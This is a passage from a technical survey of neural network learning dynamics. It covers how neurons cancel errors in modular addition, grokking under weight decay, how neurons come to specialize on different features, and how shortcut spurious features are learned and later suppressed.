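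### How the neurons' errors cancel

A neuron with one frequency cannot solve the task alone. Its wave takes similar values for several sums, and its output contains terms that have nothing to do with the right answer. For a squaring neuron with aligned phases, the contribution to the score of answer j is proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

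The term cos(ω(x + y − j)) is the useful signal. It peaks when j is the correct answer and doesn't depend on the neuron's phase φ. The other two terms do depend on φ, so they differ between neurons of the same frequency and can cancel.

Three neurons with the same frequency and strength, and with phases φ of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, are enough to show how the cancellation works. In the term with 2φ, their waves are shifted by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so they add up to zero. In the term with 4φ, the shifts are 0, 240 and 480 degrees, and 480 degrees is the same as 120, so these waves cancel too. The signal is identical in all three neurons, so it triples.

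Trained networks reach a similar balance without such careful placement. He and colleagues found that, within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle and the strengths were nearly equal. Their theory attributes the even spread to the random starting phases. Each phase shifts during training, but in their idealized equations, phases that start out uniformly distributed stay that way. The neurons therefore do not need to adjust to one another for cancellation to occur, but there must be enough of them, because a handful of random phases will rarely balance.

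Some unwanted output survives even perfect balance. The factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) also multiplies the signal, and expanding the product gives

½ cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2y − j))

The last two terms peak at twice x and twice y, and since they don't depend on φ, spreading the phases can't remove them. Adding up all frequencies turns each wave into a sharp peak, because the waves agree only where their arguments are zero. He and colleagues prove that the score of answer j is then proportional to

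−1 + (p/2)·[j = x + y] + (p/4)·[j = 2x] + (p/4)·[j = 2y]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 20 + 5 with modulus 23, the correct answer 2 gets a score of 10.5. The false peaks are at 17, which is twice 20, and at 10, which is twice 5, and each gets 4.75. All other answers get −1. The correct answer is well ahead, and because the network turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, larger weights can bring its probability as close to 1 as desired. If x and y are equal, all three peaks fall on the correct answer.

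### Testing the explanation

The formulas for cancellation assume squaring neurons, so He and colleagues tested whether they also describe the trained ReLU network by keeping its weights and replacing only the activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth and eighth powers, and the exponential function. It fell to 4.1% with the identity function and 3.6% with the cube, roughly chance for 23 possible answers.

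The difference is due to symmetry. A function's even part takes the same value at z and −z, while its odd part changes sign. ReLU has both, since it equals ½z + ½|z|. When the phases are evenly spread, the ½z terms cancel across neurons, leaving only ½|z|. The identity and the cube have no even part, and the network fails with them. The test is good evidence that the trained network relies on the even part of ReLU, which the squaring model captures.

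Another experiment measured how much each kind of diversity contributes, using hand-built networks of 128 neurons that all had the same strength and differed only in frequency and phase. With one frequency, the average loss was 1.64. It fell to 0.029 with four frequencies and 0.00000003 with eight, and was lowest with all 11. Phases mattered as much. When they covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving all 23 answers equal probability. The loss fell to 0.002 when they covered two fifths.

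Diversity therefore makes good use of a fixed number of neurons. But because these weights were set by hand, the experiment gives little evidence of how many frequencies a network needs when training can also adjust the strengths. Eight frequencies gave almost no loss, and transformers trained on the same task often use only a small share of those available.

### How weight decay removes losing frequencies

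When the training data contains every pair, the network has no reason to memorize. To study memorization, He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with a strong weight decay of 2.0. The missing pairs also disturb the competition between frequencies. Products of different frequencies sum to zero only over the full table, so on partial data the frequencies affect one another, and a mixture of them can help fit the particular pairs in the training set.

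The network fit all the training pairs by about step 2,200. Around step 1,000, it answered correctly on the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training data, such as (5, 20) and (20, 5), but its accuracy on the remaining training pairs had dropped to zero. It learned those later. Test accuracy was then about 70%, which was misleading because the network answered correctly on test pairs whose mirror image it had trained on and failed on all the others. The network adds its two inputs together before they reach the neurons, so a pair and its mirror image give the neurons the same input.

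At this point most neurons already had a leading frequency and smaller amounts of the others. Until about step 10,000, the weights kept growing overall while the losing frequencies faded, and the test loss fell sharply. After that, the training loss was close to zero and weight decay dominated, so the weights shrank. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

Weight decay applies equally to all frequencies, but the gradient rebuilds the frequency that reduces the loss and does little for the others. With the experiments' decay of 2.0 and step size of 0.0001, a weight that receives no gradient loses 0.02% of its size at each step. It would take about 3,500 steps to halve, which helps explain why the cleanup is slow.

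The same force can also remove features that the network needs. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. The runs used 368 of the 529 pairs and plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss. Four example runs illustrate the possible outcomes.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Outcome |
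|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | Memorized the training pairs without generalizing |
| 2.36 | 0.000118 | Grokked, passing 90% test accuracy at step 8,300 |
| 1.43 | 0.001248 | Fit the training pairs, then lost them again |
| 28.70 | 0.000190 | Never fit the training pairs |

The learning rate differs between these runs, so they do not isolate the effect of weight decay, but they fit the view that useful features survive only while the gradient rebuilds them faster than weight decay shrinks them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes weight decay as a threshold for the wave structure to form. That threshold cannot apply to every setup because, as Tian noted, some networks grok without weight decay.

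The strength of weight decay, λ, also affects how long generalization takes. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites an earlier result that, in networks with large initial weights, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ when λ is small, so halving the weight decay would roughly double the delay. Xu's results at the two weakest settings are close to this rule.

### The same task in a transformer

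Researchers found single-frequency neurons in a transformer before He and colleagues explained how they arise in two-layer networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the input pairs for addition modulo 113. The model had four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalization. For 433 of the neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

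The transformer relied on only 5 of the 56 available frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these from the output, the loss rose considerably. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the remaining traces of the other frequencies were slightly harmful. In the two-layer networks, by contrast, a frequency that lost in one neuron usually won in another, and all 11 remained.

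This difference seems to be common. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that networks with one layer of neurons used all the available frequencies, about half the modulus in number, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. One possible reason is that a transformer's neurons all read from the same learned embedding, so a frequency that disappears there is lost to every neuron. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that frequencies with a larger initial size or gradient were more likely to survive in learned embeddings. A head start therefore matters in both settings, but in the embedding the frequencies compete across the whole network.

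Nanda and colleagues also divided training into three phases. The transformer memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. It then built the frequency-based solution until about epoch 9,400, while the test loss stayed high. Test accuracy rose suddenly only in the third phase, cleanup, as weight decay removed the memorized solution. This phase lasted until about epoch 14,000. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, their networks did not grok.

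Both studies attribute the cleanup to weight decay, but they differ on what happens before it. In the transformer, the five final frequencies did not contribute to memorization, and the total size of the weights fell while the new solution formed. In the two-layer network of He and colleagues, the leading frequencies emerged during memorization, and the weights kept growing as the network began to generalize. The networks differed in both architecture and amount of training data, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reported that the weights of transformers shift sharply from a spread over all frequencies to a few dominant ones, which supports the general pattern but does not establish the order of events.

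### What does not carry over to language

The frequencies are the part of this account least likely to apply to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. The cancellation also depends on the frequencies, because neurons can cancel one another's errors here when their features are waves that differ only by a shift. A feature such as "mentions a dog" has no phase, so there is no obvious way for neurons to cancel errors by having evenly spaced phases.

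The competing features are also unusually independent. Frequencies do not affect one another because every pair of numbers occurs equally often. Words and topics differ greatly in how common they are, and many occur together. If "dog" and "leash" often appear in the same passages, a gradient that strengthens a neuron's response to one usually strengthens its response to the other. A common feature can also overtake a rare one that started with a larger weight, because it receives more updates.

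The way small leads grow is more likely to apply widely, because it depends on the product of read and write weights rather than on waves. Gated neurons resemble squaring neurons when their inputs are small. SiLU(z) is then close to z/2, so the activation is about half the product of the two read vectors' responses, and a squaring neuron is the special case in which both responses are the same. But the growth equations also hold only while the output is nearly uniform and the set of inputs is stable. A language model's output stops being nearly uniform early in training, when the model learns how common each token is, and the inputs to its later layers keep changing as the earlier layers learn.

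## How neurons come to learn different features

Neurons in the same layer learn different features partly because they start with different random weights and partly because they share one remaining error. Each neuron usually learns the feature that is strongest in it at the start. If this were the only influence, many neurons could learn the same feature while others went unlearned. The shared error counteracts this, because once some neurons have learned a feature, the output includes it and the signal for other neurons to learn it shrinks.

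### Two neurons and one feature

In a simple example, two ReLU neurons, A and B, read one feature that is present with strength 1. The target output is 1, and each neuron contributes its read weight times its outgoing weight. Both of A's weights start at 0.2 and both of B's at 0.1. Under gradient flow, each weight grows at a rate equal to the neuron's other weight times the remaining error.

| Stage | A's contribution | B's contribution | Error that both receive | Growth rate of B's weights |
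|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Halfway | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.158 |
| Nearly learned | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| End | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

B's contribution stops growing at 0.20 because the outputs of A and B then add up to the right answer. Without A, it would have grown to 1.

The shared error alone leaves A contributing four times as much as B, the same ratio as at the start. This ratio increases only if larger weights grow disproportionately fast, as they do in neurons that square their input. If such neurons have outgoing weights that start at 0.2 and 0.1, and read weights √2 times as large, then by the time the error is gone, A's contribution has risen from 0.016 to 0.992, while B's has risen only from 0.002 to 0.008.

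Now suppose the target also depends on a second feature, which appears on other inputs. The error on those inputs is still large, so B's read vector is pulled more strongly towards the second feature than towards the first. But if A is active on those inputs, it is pulled towards the second feature too, and more strongly than B because its outgoing weight is larger. The shared error explains why B does not also learn the first feature, but it does not explain why A learns only the first. In a network with many outputs, the write vectors help to separate the two neurons. A's write vector points towards the answers that the first feature predicts, so A gets little signal from a second feature that predicts different answers.

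### How the signal changes once features are learned

Tian analyzes these interactions in the third stage of the Li₂ framework. In the second stage, each neuron climbs its own energy function, which is a good approximation while different neurons' activations are nearly uncorrelated. Learning can make them correlated. If the output layer has reached its best fit to the current activations, with weight decay λ, the signal to the hidden layer contains the product F̃B, where

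B = (F̃ᵀF̃ + λI)⁻¹

The entries of F̃ᵀF̃ measure how similar each pair of neurons' activations are. If the neurons are uncorrelated and equally active, B only rescales the signal. Tian proves that when two neurons have similar activations, after accounting for the other neurons, the entry of B that links them is negative. Multiplying F̃ by B then subtracts some of each neuron's activation pattern from the other neuron's column.

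Suppose two neurons have centered activations f₁ and f₂ over the training examples, both of length 1 and with a dot product of 0.9. If weight decay is negligible, the first neuron's column is proportional to f₁ − 0.9f₂. This vector is perpendicular to f₂, so the component of f₁ along f₂ has been removed. The same happens to the second neuron's column, with the roles reversed, and Tian calls the effect repulsion. The theorem determines only the sign of this term. The full signal multiplies the term by further matrices, and the theorem does not determine how far apart the two read vectors will move.

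Another theorem covers features that no neuron has learned yet, for squaring neurons trained on every input pair of a task such as modular addition. The target in these tasks is a sum of separate parts, one for each frequency. Once neurons have learned some of the frequencies, the output layer can reproduce those parts, so the remaining error contains only the parts for the other frequencies. Tian proves that the energy function then loses its peaks at the learned frequencies and keeps those at the missing ones. With modulus 23, a neuron can initially settle on any of 11 frequencies, but only three remain after other neurons have learned eight.

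The proof assumes that the output layer reproduces each learned frequency exactly, which requires enough suitable neurons at that frequency. A frequency that the network has only partly learned still contributes to the error, and more neurons can learn it. By a related theorem, 2M − 2 neurons are enough to solve addition modulo M if the weights are complex-valued and the output layer has no weight decay. For modulus 23, that is 44 neurons, compared with 529 if each neuron memorized one pair of inputs.

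### An optimizer that spreads neurons out

Covering all features by chance takes many neurons. If 11 features are equally likely and each neuron learns one independently, it takes about 33 neurons on average before every feature has at least one. Tian argues that Muon, a recent optimizer, reduces this number. The gradient for a layer's read vectors is a matrix made up of perpendicular directions with different strengths. Muon keeps the directions but gives them all the same strength. If many neurons' gradients point towards one feature, that direction is strong in the matrix, and Muon scales it down relative to directions that few neurons follow.

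The theorem uses a simplified model with L perpendicular features. A neuron's component α along a feature grows in proportion to α², as in the race between frequencies, so the initial leader wins. The starting sizes come from a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent a greater than 1. The neurons also train one after another, while Muon's update still includes the gradients of those that have finished. Under these assumptions, Muon at least halves the pull towards features that other neurons have already learned, relative to the pull towards new ones. If independent neurons need T₀ on average to cover all the features, Muon needs at most

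2⁻ᵃT₀ + (1 − 2⁻ᵃ)L

For 11 equally likely features and a = 2, the number falls from 33 to about 17. The model has no shared error, so this reduction comes entirely from the optimizer. The theorem does not cover ordinary training, in which all neurons change at once.

Tian compared Muon with Adam, a widely used optimizer, on addition modulo 71 with relatively few hidden neurons. Muon reached a lower test loss, as one would expect if it covered more frequencies with the same number of neurons. But the comparison did not measure how many frequencies the neurons covered, nor did it test repulsion or the pull towards missing features. In the earlier experiment with 2,048 neurons, activations stayed nearly uncorrelated throughout training, so most pairs of neurons would have repelled each other only weakly.

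### Why a small group of neurons can take over a task

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons to compute the product of the first four numbers in a list of 35, each either 1 or −1. Training combined gradient descent with weight decay and random noise. Given enough examples, 9 neurons became strongly correlated with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other 31. Most of the remaining neurons stayed close to their initial state.

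One explanation is based on the prediction error that all the neurons share. Neurons that happen to be better aligned with the target get larger updates, which improve their alignment further. As the predictions improve, the shared error shrinks. For the less aligned neurons, the gradient eventually becomes weaker than weight decay, which then keeps their weights small.

The squaring neurons A and B show how this could work. With weight decay, training settles at a small error that is just large enough to rebuild A's weights as fast as they decay. B's weights are about a fifth as large, so the same error rebuilds them only about a fifth as fast as they decay, and they shrink toward zero. In the ReLU version, weight decay would not remove B, because both neurons' weights rebuild at the same rate relative to their size. Weight decay therefore removes the weaker neuron only if larger weights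 grow faster relative to their size.

Göring and colleagues then asked how simple a theory could be and still predict the results. They began with a mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of all other neurons on a given neuron with their average, so each neuron is an independent draw from the same distribution. This theory correctly predicted that learning begins abruptly once the number of training examples passes a threshold. But after that point, the test error of the real networks fell much faster than predicted. They attribute the gap to the averaging, because if all neurons receive the same average push, a few cannot develop much further than the rest.

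The corrected theory gives each input its own penalty on the weights attached to it. The penalty is roughly one divided by the average squared weight on that input, so inputs that already have large weights get a smaller penalty and their weights can grow further, while the penalty on irrelevant inputs rises. With this change, the predicted test error closely matched that of the trained networks across different noise levels and amounts of data.

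There is also a proof for unlimited data. In the original theory, the highest noise variance at which learning can still begin falls as 1/√(dk), where d is the number of inputs and k the number of relevant ones. In the repaired theory it falls only as 1/√k, so irrelevant inputs no longer make learning harder to start. The proof assumes that the weights already slightly favor the relevant inputs.

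This success is only indirect evidence for competition between neurons. In the repaired theory, the neurons are still independent draws, and selection happens among the inputs. The match shows that concentrating on the relevant inputs can account for the fall in test error, but not that the shared error causes this concentration. The paper describes its explanation of the concentration as a hypothesis. The task also has only one target feature, so it can show why few neurons carry out the task but not why different neurons would learn different features.

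### Neurons that start with the same feature

In these accounts, a neuron gets ahead because its initial weights match a feature better. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that one neuron can get ahead even if all of them start with the same feature. Doubling a ReLU neuron's outgoing weight a and halving its read vector w leaves its output unchanged for every input, but changes how it learns. The gradient update to w is proportional to a, and an update of the same size turns a short vector further than a long one, so the neuron's direction turns at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖.

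Under gradient flow, the imbalance a² − ‖w‖² stays constant. Wang gave eight neurons the same starting direction and the same contribution, a‖w‖ = 1/8. The target was a single ReLU neuron with a different direction. When all eight neurons had the same imbalance, they remained identical, turned towards the target together, and each learned an eighth of the feature.

In the other version, one neuron had an imbalance of +32 and the other seven had −32. The first neuron had an outgoing weight of about 5.7 and a read vector of length about 0.022, and the other seven had these two values swapped. For the same error, the first neuron's read vector initially turned about 65,000 times as fast as the others. That neuron learned the whole feature, and the contributions of the other seven fell to zero. The two networks computed the same function as each other both before and after training, but the feature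 was spread over eight neurons in one network and was in a single neuron in the other.

The proof shows that the error shrinks too quickly for the slower neurons to turn toward the feature and share it. If the imbalances are +D and −D, the fast neuron gets close to the target in a time proportional to 1/D, and the loss then falls exponentially at a rate proportional to D. From then on, each slow neuron turns by a total of at most a constant multiple of 1/D². Because these neurons still point in the wrong direction, any contribution from them adds to the error, so the gradient drives their outgoing weights, but not their read vectors, to zero. This happens even without weight decay, whereas the losing frequencies of He and colleagues mostly just grew more slowly.

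The theorem holds for any number of neurons, but it requires Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. The starting direction must lie within 60 degrees of the target, and D must exceed a threshold that rises with the number of neurons. Wang extends the result to gradient descent with small steps. For neurons that start slightly different, another theorem guarantees that the intended neuron reaches the target first. Weight decay gradually shrinks the imbalance without changing its sign. The fast neuron learns too quickly for this to affect it much, but the slow neurons lose some of their disadvantage over longer periods.

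Wang also tested two target features in ten dimensions, using eight neurons with different starting directions. Neurons 1 and 4 had the positive imbalance in one version, and neurons 2 and 3 had it in another. Each pair included one neuron that started near each target. The chosen neurons learned the two features in all 20 runs at every imbalance tested, so changing only the relative sizes of the weights changed which neurons learned the features. Starting directions still matter when there is more than one feature to learn, because other neurons sometimes kept part of the second feature when both chosen neurons started nearer the first target.

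### Learning before neurons specialize

A network can improve considerably before any neuron has learned a feature of its own. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies a network that learns to imitate a target network of the same size. All outgoing weights are fixed and equal, every training example is new, and the number of neurons k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The target's features are the read vectors of its k neurons.

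The learner first picks up the linear and quadratic parts of the target function. The linear part depends only on the sum of the target's read vectors. The quadratic part depends on WᵀW, where the rows of W are the read vectors, and many different sets of read vectors give the same WᵀW. Neither part singles out individual features, so the loss falls while each neuron's overlap with any one target feature stays tiny. Specialization begins only when the network learns from terms of higher degree. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this takes a time proportional to

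kʳ / (log k)ʳ⁻²

where r is the lowest degree above 2 that appears when one expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian inputs. For ReLU, r is 4. Doubling both the width and the number of inputs would therefore multiply the time by somewhat less than 16.

In this setting, reducing the shared error also helps neurons specialize. The linear and quadratic parts of the error add noise to the gradient, and once the network has learned them, the faint signal from individual features is easier to follow. In the paper's analysis, this speeds up specialization by a constant factor that depends on the activation function.

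Zhou and colleagues relate their results to work by Saad and Solla in the 1990s on networks with only a few neurons. In those networks, the error stays on a plateau while every neuron overlaps equally with every target feature. The plateau ends when small differences between the neurons grow exponentially. As with Wang's eight identical neurons, the neurons must differ at the start to take on separate roles.

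### Which tasks need specialized neurons

If specialization were essential to learning, a theory without neurons should fail to predict the loss. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, provide such a theory. (An ODE is an ordinary differential equation.) They replace the neurons with a list of all products of the transformed inputs, each with its own output weight. For simple targets, training then reduces to a few numbers. If the target is a single input z₁, scaled to have variance 1, the loss is

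L = ½(1 − cab)²

Here a is the input weight, b is the output weight, and c is a constant that depends on the activation function and the input's original variance. Gradient flow on a and b predicts the whole loss curve.

These predictions were compared with results from two-layer networks of about 8,000 neurons. Specialization was measured by how much each neuron's input to the activation function varied across examples.

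| Target | Specialization in the network | Does the theory predict the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | Little | Yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ | Mild | Yes, roughly |
| (z₁² − 1) + (z₂² − 1) | Strong, in about 500 neurons | No, the real loss falls earlier |

The second target shows that neurons can specialize without much effect on the loss curve, so a loss curve that fits a theory without neurons is no evidence that the neurons are all alike. The loss showed clear steps for this kind of target only when the inputs had very different variances, and the theory's predictions became worse with larger variances and smaller learning rates.

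The experiment with the third target does not establish that neurons divide two features between them, although it seems to show this. Both inputs had the same variance, and the target depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so no direction is a more natural feature than any other. The measure shows that about 500 neurons became far more responsive than the rest, which resembles the takeover by a few neurons in the experiment of Göring and colleagues. This group may have caused the early fall in the loss, but the experiment did not test this by removing it.

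Modular addition more clearly needs different neurons to do different things. When He and colleagues built networks for it by hand, the loss was high if all neurons shared one frequency or had similar phases. Turnbull and colleagues list modular addition, along with image tasks in which neurons respond to small regions, as a case where neurons specialize in ways that their equations cannot describe. A linear target, by contrast, doesn't need this specialization, because any neurons whose outputs add up to the right linear function will do.

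### What remains untested in transformers

None of these five works trained a transformer, but one part of the argument carries over directly. All neurons in a feed-forward layer add to the same residual stream, so at any given token they share one gradient with respect to that stream. Their signals differ only through their write vectors. If one neuron writes what the later layers need, the signal to other neurons with similar write vectors should shrink.

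It is unknown whether this makes neurons in a language model learn different features. The next token is rarely certain, so the error on individual tokens does not reach zero even when the model has learned a feature perfectly. Only the average signal over the tokens where the feature appears can reach zero. Learning a feature in one layer can also strengthen the signal elsewhere, because neurons in later layers may become useful only once that feature is available.

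Wang's mechanism may matter less at the start of transformer training. The read and write vectors usually have thousands of random entries, so their lengths and the ratio between them are nearly the same for every neuron in a layer. Also, unlike gradient flow, common optimizers such as AdamW do not preserve the imbalance between the two lengths.

A direct test would be to remove the neurons that respond to a feature partway through training and check whether other neurons then learn it faster than they do in an unaltered copy of the model. That would show whether the removed neurons had been slowing the others' learning, which cannot be determined from a correlation between neurons' final weights.

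## When spurious features are learned first, and what removes them

Gradient descent strengthens a neuron's response to any feature that is present when the output should be higher, whether or not that feature determines the target. It weakens the response to a spurious feature only when relying on that feature causes errors. A network therefore often learns a spurious feature first if it is easier to learn than the true one. Training may then remove it slowly, partly or not at all, depending on how often the two features disagree in the training data.

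### Two features in one neuron

A single ReLU neuron has read weights w₁ and w₂ on inputs x₁ and x₂, an outgoing weight fixed at 1, and no bias. The target equals x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. The loss is half the squared error, and both read weights start at tiny positive values.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | Target | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 − w₁ − w₂ |
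| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −w₂ |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both weights stay positive, so the neuron is on whenever either feature is present. Averaging the single-neuron update over the four inputs gives, under gradient flow,

w₁′ = 0.5(1 − w₁) − 0.1w₂

w₂′ = 0.1(1 − w₁) − 0.2w₂

At first w₁ grows at a rate of 0.5 and w₂, the weight on x₂, grows at a rate of 0.1. The weight w₂ starts to fall once it exceeds (1 − w₁)/2, which happens when w₂ is about 0.11 and w₁ is about 0.78. In the end w₁ reaches 1 and w₂ returns to zero.

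In this data set the target is 1 half of the time whether or not x₂ is present, so x₂ does not predict it. The weight on x₂ still rises because the output starts too low on every input with a target of 1, and x₂ is present in some of those inputs. Once w₁ accounts for the target, x₂ only adds error.

A feature that does correlate with the target is harder to remove. Suppose (1, 1) and (0, 0) each have probability 0.49 and the other two inputs each have probability 0.01, so that x₂ matches the target 98% of the time.

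| Time | w₁, first data set | w₂, first data set | w₁, 98% match | w₂, 98% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the two features match on 98% of inputs, both weights quickly rise to nearly 0.5, because only their sum matters on those inputs. After that, only the 2% of inputs where the features differ can shift weight from x₂ to x₁. The weight on x₂ then takes about 69 units of time to halve, compared with about 4 in the first data set.

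If the two features always occur together, learning stops when their weights add up to 1. If the weights start equal, each ends at 0.5, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two features. Weight decay helps remove losing frequencies in modular addition, but here it would favor the equal split, which has the smallest sum of squares. Removing a spurious feature therefore requires examples in which one feature occurs without the other, and removal is slow when such examples are rare.

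### A shortcut that is easier than the rule

In the example above, the two features are equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze a case in which the spurious feature is much simpler than the rule. Each input is a list of d entries, either 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two entries, meaning it is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third entry, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. Unlike either of the first two entries, the shortcut predicts the label on its own.

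The network has two layers and ReLU neurons. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once on fresh batches of examples. The authors split each neuron's read vector into four parts:

- The signal part is the component that helps the neuron compute XOR. If the outgoing weight is positive, it lies along x₁ − x₂, and if the outgoing weight is negative, along x₁ + x₂.
- The opposing part lies along the other of these two directions and works against the correct answer.
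- The spurious part is the weight on the shortcut.
- The orthogonal part covers the remaining d − 3 entries, which are noise.

At the start of training, the read vector and the outgoing weight both have size θ. The read vector's length is spread over d entries, so its component along a given direction is only about θ/√d.

The initial push on the spurious weight is about (½ − q) times the outgoing weight, regardless of what the neuron has already learned. In a very short first phase, this push gives the spurious weight the same sign as the outgoing weight in every neuron. The spurious weight then grows exponentially, because each step adds an amount proportional to η(|w_sp| + θ), where η is the learning rate.

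The push on the signal part is also multiplied by the probability that this part determines whether the neuron is on. In a random neuron, the noise entries usually determine this, so the probability is only about 1/√d. Leaving out logarithmic factors, each step increases the signal part by at most about η(‖w_sig‖ + θ/√d). The bound for the opposing part is similar. The spurious and signal parts can therefore grow by similar percentages, but the spurious part starts roughly √d times larger, or 100 times larger for inputs with 10,000 entries.

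The second phase takes up most of the training, and by then the network's answer depends almost entirely on the shortcut. Let γ be the average margin, or how strongly the output favors the correct label on examples where the shortcut is right. As γ rises, the spurious weight grows more slowly, and the bound on the signal's growth is multiplied by e^(−γ). In the first phase, the signal's only disadvantage was its smaller start, but now the shortcut also suppresses its growth.

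The main theorem requires q to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions to the shortcut become rarer as d grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This holds even after the network has processed enough examples that it would have learned XOR had there been no shortcut. The theorem covers training only up to that point, so the network could still learn XOR later.

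### Gradient starvation

The suppression of the signal resembles gradient starvation, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the effect, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) attributes it to the classification loss. With two classes, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is its margin. This factor is 0.5 before training and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once the network uses a strong feature to classify an example confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to learning its other features.

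They showed this with points in a plane and a network of 500 ReLU neurons. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. After a small shift separated the classes by a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and the Adam optimizer did not change this. The outcome fits the worked example, since after the shift the horizontal rule classifies every training point correctly.

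Pezeshki and colleagues define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength. As a remedy, they replace weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. The penalty discourages extreme confidence, and with it their equations for the individual examples no longer depend on one another.

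The proof uses a linearized network, whose read vectors barely move, so it does not apply to neurons that specialize. LaBonte and Muthukumar show a similar suppression in a network whose neurons do learn features. Starvation is not always harmful. When the losing feature is the spurious one, starvation keeps it out of the network.

### Whether the network unlearns the shortcut

If exceptions to the shortcut make up a fixed share q of the data, the spurious weight stops growing when the margin reaches log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for q = 0.1. At that point, the examples that fit the shortcut push its weight up as hard as the exceptions push it down. Both groups still push the signal's weight up, because the signal is right for all of them.

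LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long the signal then takes to overtake the shortcut in a simplified model of one neuron. The signal grows exponentially at a rate of

R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

If the signal starts at 0.01, the formula gives the following times, where one unit of time is 1/η training steps.

| Share of exceptions, q | Growth rate of the signal | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
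|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 404 |

As in the two-feature example, rarer exceptions mean slower correction. The paper does not prove this for a whole network, but its simulations with 10 neurons and 100-entry inputs are consistent with it. When exceptions were common enough, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the signal around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, though some neurons still responded mainly to the shortcut and others mainly to the signal.

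These simulations agree with earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024). In one of them, the label was the product of ten entries, each 1 or −1, and the spurious feature was the product of four other entries. The two agreed in 90% of the examples. A network of 100 neurons learned the spurious feature first. Almost all neurons that had learned it kept it, while other neurons gradually learned the true feature. When the two agreed in only about 60% of the examples, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the true one.

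Qiu and colleagues also calculate that once part of the network makes the best possible use of the shortcut, the gradient for the true feature falls to 4q(1 − q) times its usual size, which slows the learning of that feature. The gradient falls to 36% of its usual size when the shortcut fails on one example in ten, and to 4% when it fails on one in a hundred. Even at one in a hundred, their networks eventually learned the true feature perfectly.

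The loss function helps to explain why the shortcut persists. Let γ_c be the true feature's contribution to the margin and γ_s the shortcut's, which counts positively where the shortcut is right and negatively where it is wrong. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss is

L = −(1 − q) log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − q log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

Before the network learns the true feature, the best value of γ_s is log((1 − q)/q). Setting the derivative of L to zero shows that it falls to half this value as γ_c grows without limit, whereas Qiu and colleagues state that it falls to zero. For q = 0.1, it falls from 2.2 to 1.1. The shortcut's share of the total margin shrinks towards zero, but the gradient never removes the shortcut completely. A squared-error loss does remove it in the worked example, because any remaining response to x₂ makes the output miss the target.

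A more direct remedy is to keep the read vectors fixed and refit only the outgoing weights on balanced data, in which the shortcut is right half the time. Qiu and colleagues found that this works by shrinking the spurious neurons' outgoing weights relative to the other neurons' weights. It therefore corrects the output without removing the spurious feature from any read vector.

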